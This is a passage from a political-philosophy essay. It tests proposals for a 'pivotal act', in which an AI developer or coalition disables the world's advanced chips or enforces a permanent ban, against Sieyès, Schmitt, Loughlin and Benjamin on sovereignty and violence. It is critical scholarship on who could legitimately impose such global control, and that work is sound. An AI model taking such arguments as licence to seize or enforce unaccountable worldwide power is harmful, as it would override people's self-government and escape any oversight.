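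Good intentions would not have impressed Sieyès either. When the nobles offered to pay equal taxes, he replied for the Third Estate that experience had taught it not to trust "the best of laws when this comes merely as a gift of the strongest". (He was less strict in 1799, when he helped plan the coup that brought Napoleon to power, which a plebiscite then approved.) He worried little about individual selfishness, because selfish people want different things and tend to cancel one another out, but much more about the interest that a person shares with a small group. A developer that bans every powerful AI except its own has this kind of interest, even if its staff sincerely believe that they are serving everyone.

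### Whether humanity can authorise anyone

People who discuss pivotal acts often imagine the developer acting for humanity. In *The Third Estate*, a short English extract from his pamphlet, Sieyès gives two reasons for calling the nobility alien to the nation. Its powers do not come from the people, and it defends a private interest rather than the general one. A developer that prevented human extinction might well serve the general interest, since almost everybody has an interest in staying alive, but its powers would still not come from the people.

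Humanity may not be able to pass such powers to anyone. Sieyès defines a nation as a body of people who live under common laws and share one legislature, and humanity has neither. He pictures the nations of the world as individuals in a state of nature, with no common superior. He says that the Dutch parliament has no right to vote in the English one, and that three allied nations may all express the same wish without becoming "one nation, one representation, one common will".

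On Sieyès's principles, the states in a coalition ban cannot give one another authority over a state that stays out, even if they contain most of the world's population. They might be justified in stopping that state, as a country may be justified in defending itself, but they could not claim to be carrying out that state's will.

In Sieyès's first stage, separate individuals become a nation when they want to unite. He doesn't require them to have a common language or ancestry, so humanity might be able to become a nation. A common danger might produce the wish to unite, and perhaps people could form a single nation to control AI while remaining French or Nigerian for everything else. However, a developer could not want this on their behalf.

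Suppose that they did. The obvious existing candidate to represent them is the United Nations General Assembly, but its members take their instructions from governments, which are constituted powers. It also gives Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion, which conflicts with Sieyès's view that influence should follow numbers. A new assembly with one deputy for every 50,000 people would have about 160,000 members. One deputy for every ten million would give a manageable assembly of about 800, but many governments would not allow free elections to it.

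Someone might suggest asking an AI to work out what humanity would decide. Ricaud and Galushko (2026) tried something related in *Can AI agents make law?*, but their assemblies wrote constitutions for an imaginary community of AI agents, not for people. In each of forty sessions, one language model played six or seven characters, such as an idealist and a libertarian, who debated, drafted and voted. The drafts were sensible enough and contained 627 clauses, on subjects from due process to the deletion of an agent's memories.

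But the setup heavily shaped the results. Only 13 of the 40 sessions produced any provision about humans, whom the instructions hardly mentioned. One character supplied 36% of the clauses that the researchers could trace to a source, apparently because its file came first alphabetically, so it always spoke first. Ricaud and Galushko call the exercise only a "synthetic approximation of constituent power", because the models have neither sovereign political agency nor a democratic mandate. A developer that consulted such an assembly might get useful advice, but the developer would have chosen the question, the characters and the model, and no human would have authorised the answer.

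### People who do not exist yet

Supporters of pivotal acts often care a great deal about future people, and Arbital's definition concerns effects a billion years ahead. For Sieyès, the common will consists of individual wills, and people who don't exist yet have none. The interests they will have make preventing extinction more important, but they can't elect anyone.

Treating future people as voters would also, strangely, give a permanent majority to whoever spoke for them, because they will vastly outnumber everyone alive if humanity survives for long. None of them could be there to object if their representative got it wrong.

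Sieyès gives later generations some protection, because he held that no generation can fix the constitution for the next. Lembcke and Weber note that his 1789 draft declaration of rights included a right to revise the constitution periodically. By inference, this counts against a developer that imposes a permanent rule, and also against a company that risks killing everyone, since extinction would leave no later generation to decide anything. A ban that later generations could lift would do better on both counts, but it would need an institution with the power to lift it.

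### How a people can authorise its own founding

Sieyès's theory has a gap at the beginning. The nation authorises representatives to write the constitution, but somebody must already have determined who belongs to the nation. The people can't have voted on this, because a vote requires knowing who the voters are.

Sieyès says that the nation exists by natural law, before anyone makes a decision. This doesn't help much in settling who may make a constitution, because his own pamphlet places the nobility outside the nation, and nobody had voted on that either. Loughlin adds that natural law is an odd foundation for a theory whose point was that people make their own political order.

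Loughlin reports that the conservative writer Joseph de Maistre asked over whom the people are sovereign. If they are sovereign over themselves, he said, then the people who command are not the people who obey. And since the people can act only through representatives, they are a sovereign that cannot exercise its sovereignty. Rousseau had already seen a deeper version of this difficulty. People would need public spirit and unity to agree on a good founding, but only the founding could give them these qualities.

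One response, given by the jurist Hans Kelsen, is that legal science must presuppose a basic norm at the top of the legal order and leave the question of who authorised it to politics. Loughlin thinks this omits what a theory of constitutions ought to explain. He is equally dissatisfied with Schmitt, who presupposes a people that already exists as a unity.

Loughlin calls his own account relational and draws on the legal philosopher Hans Lindahl. For Lindahl, as Loughlin presents him, a founding act exercises the power of a people and at the same time brings that people into being. Lindahl relies on Paul Ricoeur's distinction between two kinds of identity, being the same thing over time and being a self that can begin something. On this view, a people can act as a "we" without having existed all along.

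Suppose somebody in a block of flats pins up a notice saying "We, the tenants' association, will meet on Tuesday" when no association exists. If the tenants come, argue, elect a chair and go on treating the association as theirs, the notice turns out to have been its first act. If nobody comes, the notice founds nothing. Lindahl accepts that someone has to take the initiative in saying who belongs and what they have in common, and at that moment nobody can have authorised it.

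The claim that every founding starts with an uninvited initiative is more useful to a developer than anything in Sieyès. If it is true, a lack of prior authorisation can't be a decisive objection to a pivotal act. Loughlin also accepts that foundings often involve war or revolution. A developer could say that it was taking the initiative on humanity's behalf, and that a human "we" would form around the ban.

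Loughlin's account also contains the reply, which uses Hobbes's distinction between a sovereign whom people institute by agreeing among themselves and one who acquires power over them by force. Loughlin says constituent power belongs only to the first. He makes this point against a scholar who had used the term "external constituent powers" for the outside powers that imposed an order on Kosovo, Montenegro and Bosnia. He also calls it a fallacy to equate constituent power with material power, and the ability to disable the world's chips is material power. In his account, constituent power exists only once a multitude recognises itself as a unity.

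The tenants showed that they recognised the association by turning up when they could have stayed at home. Nobody can opt out of a standing ban, so we could learn very little from people's obedience about whether they regarded the ban as their own. To find out, the developer would need to give them a real opportunity to refuse.

Loughlin wants that opportunity to last. He takes from the French philosopher Claude Lefort the idea that modern democracy leaves the place of power empty. Anyone may claim to speak for the people, but nobody can own that position, and constituent power keeps open the question of who represents them. The coalition ban could leave the question open if its members could amend the treaty and the people under it could challenge the enforcers. Supporters of a strict ban have reason to dislike this, since they think the world could not survive a single failure, whereas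 Loughlin's ordinary examples are constitutions, which people can rewrite if they get them wrong.

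## Schmitt on suspending an order and founding a new one

From June 1789 until September 1791 the French lived under an assembly that was still writing the constitution meant to limit it. Sieyès had explained why the nation's representatives might write a constitution, but he said much less about the power they held in the meantime. Carl Schmitt (1888–1985), a German constitutional lawyer, studied that interval. He distinguished suspending a constitution from founding one, a distinction we need for thinking about pivotal acts. Borrowing from him is uncomfortable because he put his learning at Hitler's service in 1933.

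During the First World War, Schmitt worked in Munich for the army staff that administered martial law in Bavaria. In April 1919, revolutionaries proclaimed a soviet republic in the city. Volunteer units crushed it within weeks and summarily executed hundreds of people. Schmitt left the army that summer, and in 1921 he published a history of dictatorship, translated into English as *Dictatorship* (2014).

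### Two kinds of dictatorship

In the early Roman Republic, a dictator was an official. When the city was in danger, the Senate asked a consul to appoint one for at most six months. Nobody could veto his orders or appeal against them, and custom expected him to resign as soon as he had finished the job. Machiavelli, who admired the office, stressed that the dictator could do anything to meet the danger except make new laws or alter the constitution. In 82 BC Sulla took the title for an indefinite period, and Caesar later held it for life. Schmitt says in his short article *Dictatorship* (1926) that these two had nothing in common with the older dictators except the name.

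For Schmitt, every dictator is a kind of commissioner, sent by someone else to deal with a particular danger. He may ignore the law as far as the job requires, and he works to make himself unnecessary. If a ruler ignores the law without pursuing any definite result, Schmitt calls him a despot.

In a *commissarial* dictatorship, an authority established by the constitution appoints a dictator, who suspends the constitution to protect it. Schmitt traces the argument to Abraham Lincoln, who broke parts of the American constitution during the Civil War and said he was saving the whole. The constitution remains valid during the suspension, although it is not applied.

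A *sovereign* dictator seeks to remove the whole existing order and appeals to a constitution that nobody has written yet. Schmitt acknowledges that this looks like plain force, since a future constitution can't authorise anyone. He answers with Sieyès's idea of constituent power. If the people can always make a new constitution, they remain when the old one has gone, and the dictator can claim to be their commissioner even though he gives them orders.

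The French National Convention is Schmitt's main example. It met in September 1792 to draft a constitution, and voters approved the draft the following summer. Schmitt held that this completed the task the people had given the deputies. But France was at war and parts of it were in revolt, so in October 1793 the Convention declared the government "revolutionary" until peace came, and the new constitution never took effect.

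His other example is Germany, where a council of six socialists took charge in November 1918 without a vote. It held elections within ten weeks, and in February 1919 the elected deputies met at Weimar as a National Assembly. No law limited what they could do until their constitution took effect that August. They then stayed on as an ordinary parliament until June 1920, whereas Sieyès would have had them disband.

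### Emergency powers under the Weimar constitution

Article 48 of that constitution allowed the president to take the "necessary measures", with troops if need be, when public order was in serious danger. He could suspend seven basic rights, including personal liberty, free expression and property. He had to inform the Reichstag, the parliament, at once, and withdraw any measure it objected to. The drafters promised a further law to settle the details, which members of all parties expected soon, but the Reichstag never passed it.

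Most German lawyers thought that the president could suspend only the seven listed rights, but Schmitt disagreed. As his translator George Schwab explains, Schmitt found from the drafts that different committees had written the sentence on "necessary measures" and the sentence on rights. He argued that the second did not limit the first, so the president could also make exceptions to other articles.

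Schmitt still classed the power as commissarial. The constitution gave it to the president, so he could not use it to turn the republic into a monarchy. "Either sovereign dictatorship or constitution; the one excludes the other," Schmitt wrote. Yet he conceded that, until the missing law was passed, the president's power was in substance a remnant of the Assembly's sovereign dictatorship. He also warned that a republic could not rely on such a stopgap for ever.

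The power was broad in practice. In 1923 an army commander used it to forbid the parliament of Saxony to meet, and a government commissioner dismissed Saxon ministers. In July 1930 the Reichstag used its constitutional right to cancel a set of emergency decrees. President Hindenburg then used his own constitutional power to dissolve the Reichstag, and issued the decrees again.

### Who decides on the exception

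Schmitt opened *Political Theology* (1922, trans. Schwab) with the sentence "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." By an exception he means a danger so extreme that the ordinary rules no longer fit it. Nobody can list in advance what such a danger will look like or what will end it, so a constitution can at most say who may act, and it need not even do that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt*, sovereignty for him depends on whether somebody can in fact suspend the law and then use force to restore normal conditions.

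According to the argument from enforcement, a developer would be sovereign because it would have to monitor everyone's chips. Schmitt's definition seems to lead to the same conclusion more directly, since a developer that judges AI to be an emergency and disables the world's advanced chips has apparently decided on the exception for eight billion people.

But breaking the law is different from suspending it. A burglar doesn't decide on the exception, because the law against burglary still applies to him. A developer that carried out a single strike would be in the same position. Schmitt's definition of the sovereign also requires restoring normal conditions, which the developer would not have done, since it would have left.

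A developer running a standing ban meets the definition, at least where AI is concerned. It also escapes a limit on Schmitt's sovereign. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a sovereign who ignored prevailing attitudes could hardly suspend the law successfully, because he needs the support of a large and powerful group. In Schmitt's day that group included the soldiers and officials whom the developer's machines would replace.

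For now, governments still decide when to make exceptions to the rules on AI. *The Captured Exception*, an online essay, applies Schmitt to an event of June 2026. By its account, the US Commerce Secretary sent the AI company Anthropic a one-page letter demanding an export licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models. The company had no practical way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide. Ten days earlier, the president had signed an order that disclaimed any compulsory licensing of AI. The essay argues that the letter, not the order, revealed who was sovereign. If the account is right, one official could stop a leading developer with a letter, so a developer that meant to perform a pivotal act would first have to escape that official's power.

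### A constitution as a decision

In *Constitutional Theory* (1928), Schmitt defines a constitution as a people's complete decision about the type and form of its political unity. Constituent power is the political will that can make this decision. He did not think the decision needed a higher rule, such as Kelsen's basic norm, to be valid.

This lets Schmitt separate the constitution from the many laws written into the constitutional document. In 1918 and 1919 the Germans chose a democratic, federal republic with a parliament and the rule of law. The Weimar Constitution also required schools to give every pupil a copy of it on leaving, but that was not a decision about Germany's political existence. Schmitt thought that a legislature could amend such details, but that abolishing the basic decision would usurp the people's power, however large the majority that voted for it.

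A ban on large clusters of AI chips looks like one of the details, perhaps comparable to a law on explosives. If so, a developer who imposed one would not have founded a new order. But Schmitt also held that a people ceases to exist as an independent political community once somebody else decides who its enemies are and whether it may fight them. A government might believe that a rival's secret AI project threatened its country and that only an AI of its own could meet the threat. Whoever enforced the ban would decide whether the government could act on that belief. On Schmitt's view, enforcing the ban against states would therefore affect their existence as independent political communities, even though the rule is narrow.

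### Four tests for the three cases

Schmitt's distinction supplies four questions to ask anyone who claims emergency power, though he never wrote it out as a checklist. Who gave the commission? Which order will this person restore or create? What task and time period limit the power? Who can end it?

The constitution commissioned the Weimar president to restore it, and the Reichstag could cancel his measures. The voters commissioned the Weimar Assembly to create a new order by writing a constitution, and its power ended when it finished. The answers to the same questions for the three test cases follow.

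| | Single strike | Standing ban | Coalition ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gave the commission? | Nobody | Nobody, though the developer may claim to act for humanity | The member governments, but no state outside |
| Which order? | The old one continues | A new one for AI | The members' own orders, with a new rule over outsiders |
| What task and term? | One act, then nothing | Preventing dangerous AI, with no end date | The same task, with no end date |
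| Who can end it? | There is nothing left to end | Only the developer | The members |
| Verdict | Neither kind of dictatorship | A ruler in its own right, unless it really answers to a people | Delegated power over members, foreign rule over outsiders |

The single strike comes closest to a commissarial dictatorship, since the old order survives and the developer goes away, but it fails on the first question. Schmitt discusses cases in which somebody has to save the state by a step no law provides for, and he says lawyers often justify such steps. But the rescuer in those cases is always an organ of the state, which a private company is not. Under Schmitt's categories, the strike is therefore a breach of the law, perhaps a justified one.

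The standing ban is harder to judge. The developer's lack of a commission doesn't settle the matter, because Schmitt also counts as a sovereign dictator an unelected revolutionary party that merely appeals to the people's true will, and the developer could make the same appeal. The third question raises a stronger objection. The task has to be one that somebody can finish, and nobody can finish preventing dangerous AI, because people could always try again to build it. A defender could answer that the ban will end once researchers know how to build a superintelligence safely. That is a real end point, but under the standing ban the developer decides whether anyone has reached it.

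Schmitt's account of Oliver Cromwell suggests that the developer would instead be a sovereign. Cromwell first commanded the English army on behalf of the Long Parliament, which made him a commissarial dictator. His commission ended when he dissolved that parliament in April 1653. He then said that God had given him power, and did not claim to hold it for the people. When he dismissed his last parliament in 1658, he called on God to be the judge. Schmitt therefore considers him a sovereign after 1653, not a dictator of either kind. A developer that justified its rule by the value of humanity's survival, and not by anything that living people had asked for, would be in much the same position. Survival is a better-attested good than Cromwell's mission, but neither justification gives anyone the power to dismiss the ruler.

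Under the coalition ban, the member governments have given one another a limited power, which they can take back. Schmitt accepted that states could form a federation by agreement, although joining would change each of them. For states outside the coalition, the closest case he discusses is the protectorate. He describes treaties that let one country decide for itself when to intervene in another to protect the other's independence or public order, and cites the 1903 agreement between the United States and Cuba. He thought such treaties took away the weaker state's constituent power. Unlike Cuba, which had at least signed, a state outside the coalition would be subject to intervention under a treaty it had refused.

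### A people who have yet to speak

Many people who want to end the AI risk period do not want whoever ends it to settle humanity's future as well. They hope for what philosophers such as Toby Ord and William MacAskill call a *long reflection*, a long, stable period in which humanity is safe from extinction and works out what it wants before doing anything irreversible. Neither philosopher proposes that a developer should impose it. But a developer that combined a long reflection with a standing ban would in effect be promising to hold power only until humanity had made up its mind.

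This closely resembles the appeal a sovereign dictator makes. Schmitt describes a situation in which disorder or outside pressure prevents the people from exercising their constituent power, so somebody must first clear the obstacles away. The dictator rules on behalf of a will that nobody has yet been able to express. In the 1926 article, Schmitt adds that the revolutionary party rules provisionally until the people can decide freely, but the party itself decides when that time has come, which should worry anyone attracted to the promise.

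The Convention's "until peace" was an open-ended promise, because the Convention itself would judge when the condition was met. An uncle who must hand over his niece's inheritance when she turns eighteen is a trustee. If he only has to hand it over when he finds her mature enough, he can keep it until he dies without breaking his word, and he may sincerely believe every year that she needs a little longer.

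The developer would also have no instructions to disobey. On Schmitt's reading of Sieyès, the constituent will has to stay indefinite, because once it takes a fixed shape it becomes a constituted power. The people's commissioner is therefore formally completely dependent on them, but almost nothing binds him in what he decides. During a long reflection, humanity would by definition not have reached its conclusions, so nobody could show that the developer was acting against them.

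A defender can reply that extinction would also end the reflection, but that doesn't explain why whoever stops dangerous AI should also decide when the reflection is over.

The defender also has to say what happens if humanity decides early to lift the ban. If the developer gives way, people can bring the danger back by voting for it. If it refuses, they can decide everything except the matter on which it overruled them. Schmitt's constituent power has no such exception, because the people can always will something else. A liberal might defend the exception as a protection for the minority who don't want to be killed by other people's decision, and that seems reasonable. But a developer that relied on this defence could no longer claim that it was only holding power until the people could decide.

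The German council of 1918 shows how a provisional ruler can make the promise believable. It had no commission either, but it set an early date for elections, and the Assembly took over the government before it had written any of the constitution. A developer could do something similar by handing control of its enforcement system to an elected body at the start of the reflection. If it waited until the end, people would have to trust it throughout.

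### Schmitt against the act

Schmitt's work also contains reasons to reject a pivotal act, starting with his idea of a people. He thought that a people must already exist as a political unity before it can adopt a constitution. For him, this means that its members distinguish friends from enemies and would fight and die for one another. Humanity does not meet this condition, because Schmitt thought it had no enemy, at least not on this planet.

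A pivotal act is meant to strike before anybody has built a hostile superintelligence, so it would target engineers, companies and governments. They would be the enemy in Schmitt's sense, even if someone could argue that a hostile superintelligence would be the enemy that humanity lacks.

His standard of consent is easier to meet. He held that the people could speak through plebiscites, approving or refusing what a leader puts to them but never choosing the question. A developer could hold a worldwide vote on the ban and, if people approved, claim to have met this standard. That ought to count against the standard, because the vote is only an opinion poll if the system would keep running after a "no".

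He also distrusted anyone who fought in the name of humanity. In *The Concept of the Political*, he argues that a state which does so is trying to monopolise a universal word, and that this denies its enemy's humanity. In *Is Carl Schmitt Still Relevant to Contemporary Public Law?* (Kumm, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025), Ewa Atanassow explains that he saw particular cultural and economic interests, mostly English and American, behind universal principles. He also thought that such wars become more total, because once one side fights for justice, its opponent is a criminal and neutrality looks like complicity. In the older European law of war, as he described it, both sides fought as legitimate opponents and could make peace without settling who was guilty, while other states could stay neutral.

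Some of this applies well here. A developer or coalition that believes it is preventing extinction will find it hard to treat a country with a secret chip factory as a legitimate opponent with a different opinion. It can't easily accept neutral countries either, since one of them might host the next project. The enforcers would very probably come from the countries that already lead in AI, which gives outsiders a decent reason to suspect that the rule serves those countries.

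Schmitt wanted the great powers to divide the world into territories and stay out of one another's affairs, but this remedy doesn't transfer to a superintelligence, which would not be confined by borders. His history is also doubtful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces his objection partly to the Allies' treatment of Germany after 1918, and during the Second World War he used his theory of territorial order to defend German conquest. The Nazi regime rejected any idea of universal humanity, yet it fought the most total war of the century.

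### The restrainer

In the New Testament's second letter to the Thessalonians, a "man of lawlessness" must appear before the end of the world, but something or someone is holding him back. Early Christian writers often took this restrainer, called the *katechon* in Greek, to be the Roman Empire. In *The Nomos of the Earth* (1950), Schmitt argued that the medieval emperors understood their office in this way, as a duty to delay the end of the world, not to build a perfect society.

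By inference, this describes the operator of a permanent AI ban better than either kind of dictatorship does. The operator only has to keep the catastrophe from happening today, and needn't promise a new constitution or any future people who will approve of it. This modest aim is attractive, particularly to people who think that most plans to remake the world end badly.

It also removes every natural stopping point, because a restrainer's work is never finished. The question about task and term therefore has no answer. Success is hard to check too, since each day the world survives seems to show that the restrainer is needed. Someone who thinks the danger was exaggerated could hardly prove it while the ban prevents anyone from testing it, and anyone who opposes the restrainer appears to favor the apocalypse.

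The theology does not even make clear who is who. In a 1900 story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, the Antichrist is a brilliant and charitable man who unites the world and gives it peace. A believer could cast the operator of a worldwide ban in either role. Schmitt would probably have leaned towards the Antichrist, since on some interpretations he thought that only God, at the end of history, could free people from political enmity. Readers who don't share that faith have little reason to accept conclusions that rest on it.

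### The liberal objections and 1933

Liberal critics say that Schmitt makes emergencies more lawless than they have to be. He is right that nobody can foresee every danger, but law also contains rules about who may decide, for how long and subject to whose review, and these rules work without a forecast of the danger. Rome's six-month limit on dictators worked this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that in many Western democracies nobody seems able to suspend the whole law, yet these countries plainly have legal orders. They may be badly prepared for an extreme emergency, but that would be a reason to prepare them better rather than to look for a sovereign.

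Schmitt's comparison with self-defence doesn't hold up well either. He suggests that only the person under attack can judge whether to hit back, and that the same is true of a people. But a political community can disappear while all its members live on, whereas a person who loses a fight may die. Extinction would kill the members too, so the comparison is stronger for AI than it was for Schmitt's nations, although one company would still be judging for everyone else.

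John Locke accepted in the seventeenth century that rulers sometimes have to act without a law, or even against one, as when they pull down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading. According to *The Captured Exception*, he also warned that good rulers who use this power well are the most dangerous to liberty, because worse ones will cite them as precedents. The essay also reports that US presidents had declared 77 national emergencies under a single statute by autumn 2025. All were supposed to be temporary, but 46 were still in force, the oldest dating from 1979.

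Schmitt's career is evidence about his theory. In 1932 he argued that parties that meant to destroy the constitution should not get an equal chance to win power under it, and he wanted Hindenburg to use his emergency powers to the full. He intended this against the Nazis as well as the Communists. But he changed sides within months of Hitler becoming chancellor. He published a plan for a one-party state in 1933, defended Hitler's killing of political opponents, and worked to purge German law of Jewish influence, and he never apologised for any of this. Schwab notes that in the new edition of *Political Theology* Schmitt cut his favourable references to Erich Kaufmann, a former friend who was Jewish. Rivals who thought Schmitt a turncoat pushed him out of his leading posts in 1936.

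Scholars disagree about how much of this was ambition and how much followed from his ideas. In *Carl Schmitt on the Transformations of the People in Modernity*, Herrero partly defends him, arguing that his theory is not itself authoritarian populism and that he was showing that all politics since the French Revolution has to take that form. The record fits better with the view that his ideas led him there. When the Nazis took power, he called it a true revolution in which the German people had exercised their constituent power, and his theory gave him no reason to say anything else. Its test is whether a people stands behind the new order, and a government that has silenced its opponents can always claim that one does.

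The four questions would have done better, but only if someone had pressed the last one, whether the power could be taken back. In March 1933 the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act, which allowed Hitler's government to make laws by itself. On paper the government had a commission from parliament, a task stated in the act's title (relieving the distress of the people and the country), and a term of four years. In principle the Reichstag could have taken the power back. But the government had already arrested many of the deputies who would have voted for that, and four years later a Reichstag full of Nazis renewed the act.

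## Benjamin on violence that makes law and violence that keeps it

Schmitt thought that a legal order needs somebody who can step outside the law to save it. Walter Benjamin (1892–1940), a German critic and philosopher, agreed that force stands behind every legal order, but he took this as a reason to hope that people might one day do without such orders. He published the essay "Critique of Violence" in 1921. By then, Germany's new democratic government had used volunteer units against left-wing risings, and in January 1919 soldiers had murdered the revolutionaries Rosa Luxemburg and Karl Liebknecht in Berlin. Whittington (2018), in *Walter Benjamin's Zur Kritik der Gewalt*, quotes the historian Mark Jones, who finds that the state's violence in those months killed proportionally far more people than that of its opponents on the extreme left.

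### Gewalt, and why good ends don't settle the matter

*Gewalt*, the word in the German title of Benjamin's essay, can mean violence but also authority. Germans call legislative power *gesetzgebende Gewalt* and the power of the state *Staatsgewalt*. The French philosopher Jacques Derrida stresses this in his essay on Benjamin, *Force of Law* (1990), reprinted in *Deconstruction and the Possibility of Justice*, edited by Cornell, Rosenfeld and Carlson (1992). He thinks "violence" alone is an inadequate translation. In the English version of Benjamin's essay (Benjamin 1978), a cause is violent in the precise sense only when it bears on moral issues, which belong to law and justice. By this definition, an arsonist's fire is *Gewalt* but an earthquake that flattens a factory is not.

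Benjamin asks whether violence can be a moral means at all. Judging violence by its purpose, as most people do, would only tell us when to use it. He thinks two schools of legal thought avoid his question. Natural lawyers, who believe in standards of justice above any government's law, hold that a just end justifies the means, and see using force for such an end as no more troubling than walking towards something one wants. Benjamin says this view gave the French revolutionary Terror its ideology. Positive lawyers, who recognise only the law that societies have made, trust lawful means to guarantee a just result. Both schools assume that just ends and justified means go together. Benjamin sets ends aside and asks how violence affects the legal relations between people.

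Defenders of pivotal acts usually argue like the natural lawyers Benjamin describes, since they hold that preventing extinction would justify extreme measures. However good the end, Benjamin would still ask what the act does to everyone else's legal position. But his method doesn't weigh ends, so someone who follows it can't explain why disabling a rival's chips to prevent extinction is any better than disabling them to protect one's profits.

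### How strikes and wars make law

Modern states forbid private violence even when it serves a decent purpose. Benjamin suggests that they do so less to protect the aims of particular laws than to protect the law itself, because any violence outside the law threatens it merely by existing. He thinks this explains why the public often secretly admires a great criminal whose aims it finds repellent. He is most interested in two cases where states have had to tolerate the use of force by others.

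One of Benjamin's examples is the strike. He accepts that a strike can be a simple withdrawal from work, which hardly looks violent. But when workers will return once they get a concession, he calls the strike extortion and therefore violence. A government can tolerate this in one factory. When every industry stops at once, it objects that the right to strike was never meant to cover a general strike, and it takes emergency measures because the strikers could now change the legal order itself.

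The other case is war. Wars begin as what Benjamin calls predatory violence, which, like a robbery, aims only to seize something. But the victors hold a peace ceremony even in societies with hardly any constitution, and even when nobody could dislodge them. The ceremony turns the new state of affairs into new law, above all by fixing a border. The losers get rights too, and in a sense these are equal, because neither side may cross the same line. Benjamin is suspicious of this equality, and recalls the novelist Anatole France's joke that the law forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges. By inference, a coalition ban would have the same flaw, because it would set the same limit for every country but leave a country that already had the best AI engineers much better placed than one that had none.

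Benjamin distinguishes law-founding violence ("lawmaking" in the English version), which establishes law, from law-preserving violence, which upholds existing law. His example of law-preserving violence is conscription, in which the state compels its citizens to serve its legal purposes. He adds that violence used as a means loses all validity if it claims neither role.

### Whether breaking chips makes law

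A developer that destroyed the world's advanced chips without injuring anybody would still be committing *Gewalt* by Benjamin's standard. He counts some strikes as violent although the strikers touch no one, and he says that states conceded the right to strike in the hope of forestalling violence such as sabotage and the burning of factories. He does say that nonviolent means belong most naturally to conflicts over goods, but he is thinking of people who reach an agreement about the goods, for example at a conference. The developer would destroy the goods to avoid having to reach an agreement with anyone.

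It is less clear whether a single strike founds law. The developer issues no rule and doesn't stay for a peace ceremony, so the strike looks merely predatory, and by Benjamin's strict standard it has no validity.

However, Benjamin also says that laws and borders were at first unwritten, so a man could cross one without knowing it and suffer for it. An engineer considering ordering new chips after the strike is in a similar position. Nobody has told her that large clusters are forbidden, but she saw what happened to the last ones. If she holds back, the strike has drawn a border. She will hold back only if she thinks another strike is possible, and she has no reason to think so if everybody knows the developer has disbanded. The single strike therefore founds law only to the extent that people doubt the developer has gone.

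Governments might treat the strike as a rival claim to make law in any case. Lichtenstein, in *Sovereignty, Genealogy, and the Critique of State Violence*, notes that states often ignore ordinary lawbreaking. On his reading of Benjamin, they turn to force when they meet "counter-law", conduct that sets up a rule of its own against theirs. His example, taken from Michel Foucault, is the 1639 revolt of the Nu-pieds in France, in which the rebels rejected the king's law and developed their own. Similarly, a motorist who sets up a checkpoint and fines other drivers competes with the law in a way that a speeding motorist does not. A developer that melted the chips would probably look like the motorist at the checkpoint, whatever it said about its intentions.

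Under a standing ban the roles would reverse, because the developer would make the rule and any laboratory that resisted would represent the counter-law. A state can leave alone many people who quietly evade its rules. But if one hidden project could kill everyone, the developer would have to pursue even quiet evaders, making it less tolerant than an ordinary state, at least about AI.

### From founding to policing

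Benjamin criticises the police most harshly. Force that founds law has to be proved by victory, and force that preserves law may not be used for new aims, but he thinks the police escape both limits. They enforce the law but can also issue orders of their own, and they step in "for security reasons" in countless legally unclear cases. He calls their power formless and compares it to a ghostly presence throughout the life of civilised states.

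A standing ban begins with an act of founding, when the developer first disables everybody's chips. The developer then finds clusters, decides whether each one is dangerous, and shuts down those that are, which looks like ordinary enforcement. But it also has to keep deciding what the ban covers. If a hospital wants to train a model on its scans, refusing looks like applying the ban but may extend it. The developer therefore goes on founding law in small steps, and it can do so by updating its software, without having to win a war each time.

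Even Benjamin's picture of the police may be too mild for a ban that works perfectly. He says that law threatens people but doesn't strictly deter them, because a lawbreaker can always hope to escape. If the developer's system caught every attempt, that hope would disappear, and the ban would be more like a locked door than a law, because people could no longer disobey it and argue about it in court afterwards.

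Whittington discusses an objection from the philosopher Axel Honneth, who thinks Benjamin turned the police abuses of his own time into a thesis about all constitutional states and could not imagine democratic control. Whittington replies that these abuses were not isolated in the Germany of 1919, and that similar abuses have happened in settled democracies. She cites the American prison at Guantánamo Bay and a series of wrongful convictions in Britain.

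Honneth is right that even a long list of abuses can't show that police power must escape the law. Whittington's examples partly support Honneth, since riots and scandals in Britain led to a statute protecting suspects and a commission that reviews convictions. But nobody could impose such reforms on a developer enforcing a standing ban, because it would answer to no parliament or court. Benjamin may have exaggerated about the German police, but his description would fit the developer well. The inspectors of a coalition ban would fall somewhere between the police and the developer, depending on whether anyone could overrule them.

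Benjamin also claims that the spirit of the police is less devastating under an absolute king than in a democracy, because the king both makes the law and carries it out. By this reasoning, a developer that openly ruled would be less corrupt than treaty inspectors who quietly stretched their definitions. That seems wrong, or at least incomplete, because inspectors who claim to be bound by a treaty give their critics a standard to hold them to, which the developer would not.

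### Niobe and Korah

Late in the essay, Benjamin turns to the Greek myth of Niobe, a queen who boasted that she had more children than the goddess Leto. Leto's son and daughter, Apollo and Artemis, killed Niobe's children in response. Benjamin thinks the killing created a law rather than punishing her, since she had broken no existing one. It showed where the boundary lay between mortals and gods, and Niobe stayed alive, grieving and guilty, to mark it. He calls this *mythic violence* and says that all law-founding violence is of the same kind, because it establishes somebody's power.

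He contrasts this with *divine violence*, which destroys law without founding any. His example is the story in the biblical Book of Numbers in which Korah leads a revolt against Moses and the earth swallows the rebels. Benjamin says that God struck them without threat or bloodshed, and purified them as he destroyed them.

The example is shaky. Whittington doubts that anyone could describe these people as a sacrifice that God merely accepted, since nobody asked for their consent before the earth swallowed them. In the biblical text, Moses also announces the judgment before it comes. A priest then hammers the rebels' bronze censers into a covering for the altar, as a reminder that only Aaron's descendants may offer incense. So this destruction also left a rule and a marker, much as Niobe's did.

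### Whether a pivotal act could be divine

Someone attracted to pivotal acts could easily see the single strike as divine violence, since it comes without warning, sheds no blood, and leaves no ruler or rule behind. The political theorist James Martel offers a fitting image in an interview with Evans, *Walter Benjamin's "The Critique of Violence"* (2025). Numa, a legendary king of Rome, pretended that a goddess had given him his laws on golden tablets. Martel imagines the goddess really appearing, smashing the tablets and leaving without a word. He counts this as divine violence because it destroys a false claim to authority and puts nothing in its place. On this reading, a developer who destroyed the chips might be doing the same.

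I don't think this comparison works. Numa's tablets contained a false claim about who had the right to command, whereas chips are just equipment. Benjamin hoped for an end to state power, but smashing chips would humiliate governments and leave their authority intact. A pivotal act is also a means by definition, since the developer acts to prevent a catastrophe, while divine violence is not a means to an end. Benjamin's classification therefore puts pivotal acts with the violence that founds or preserves law.

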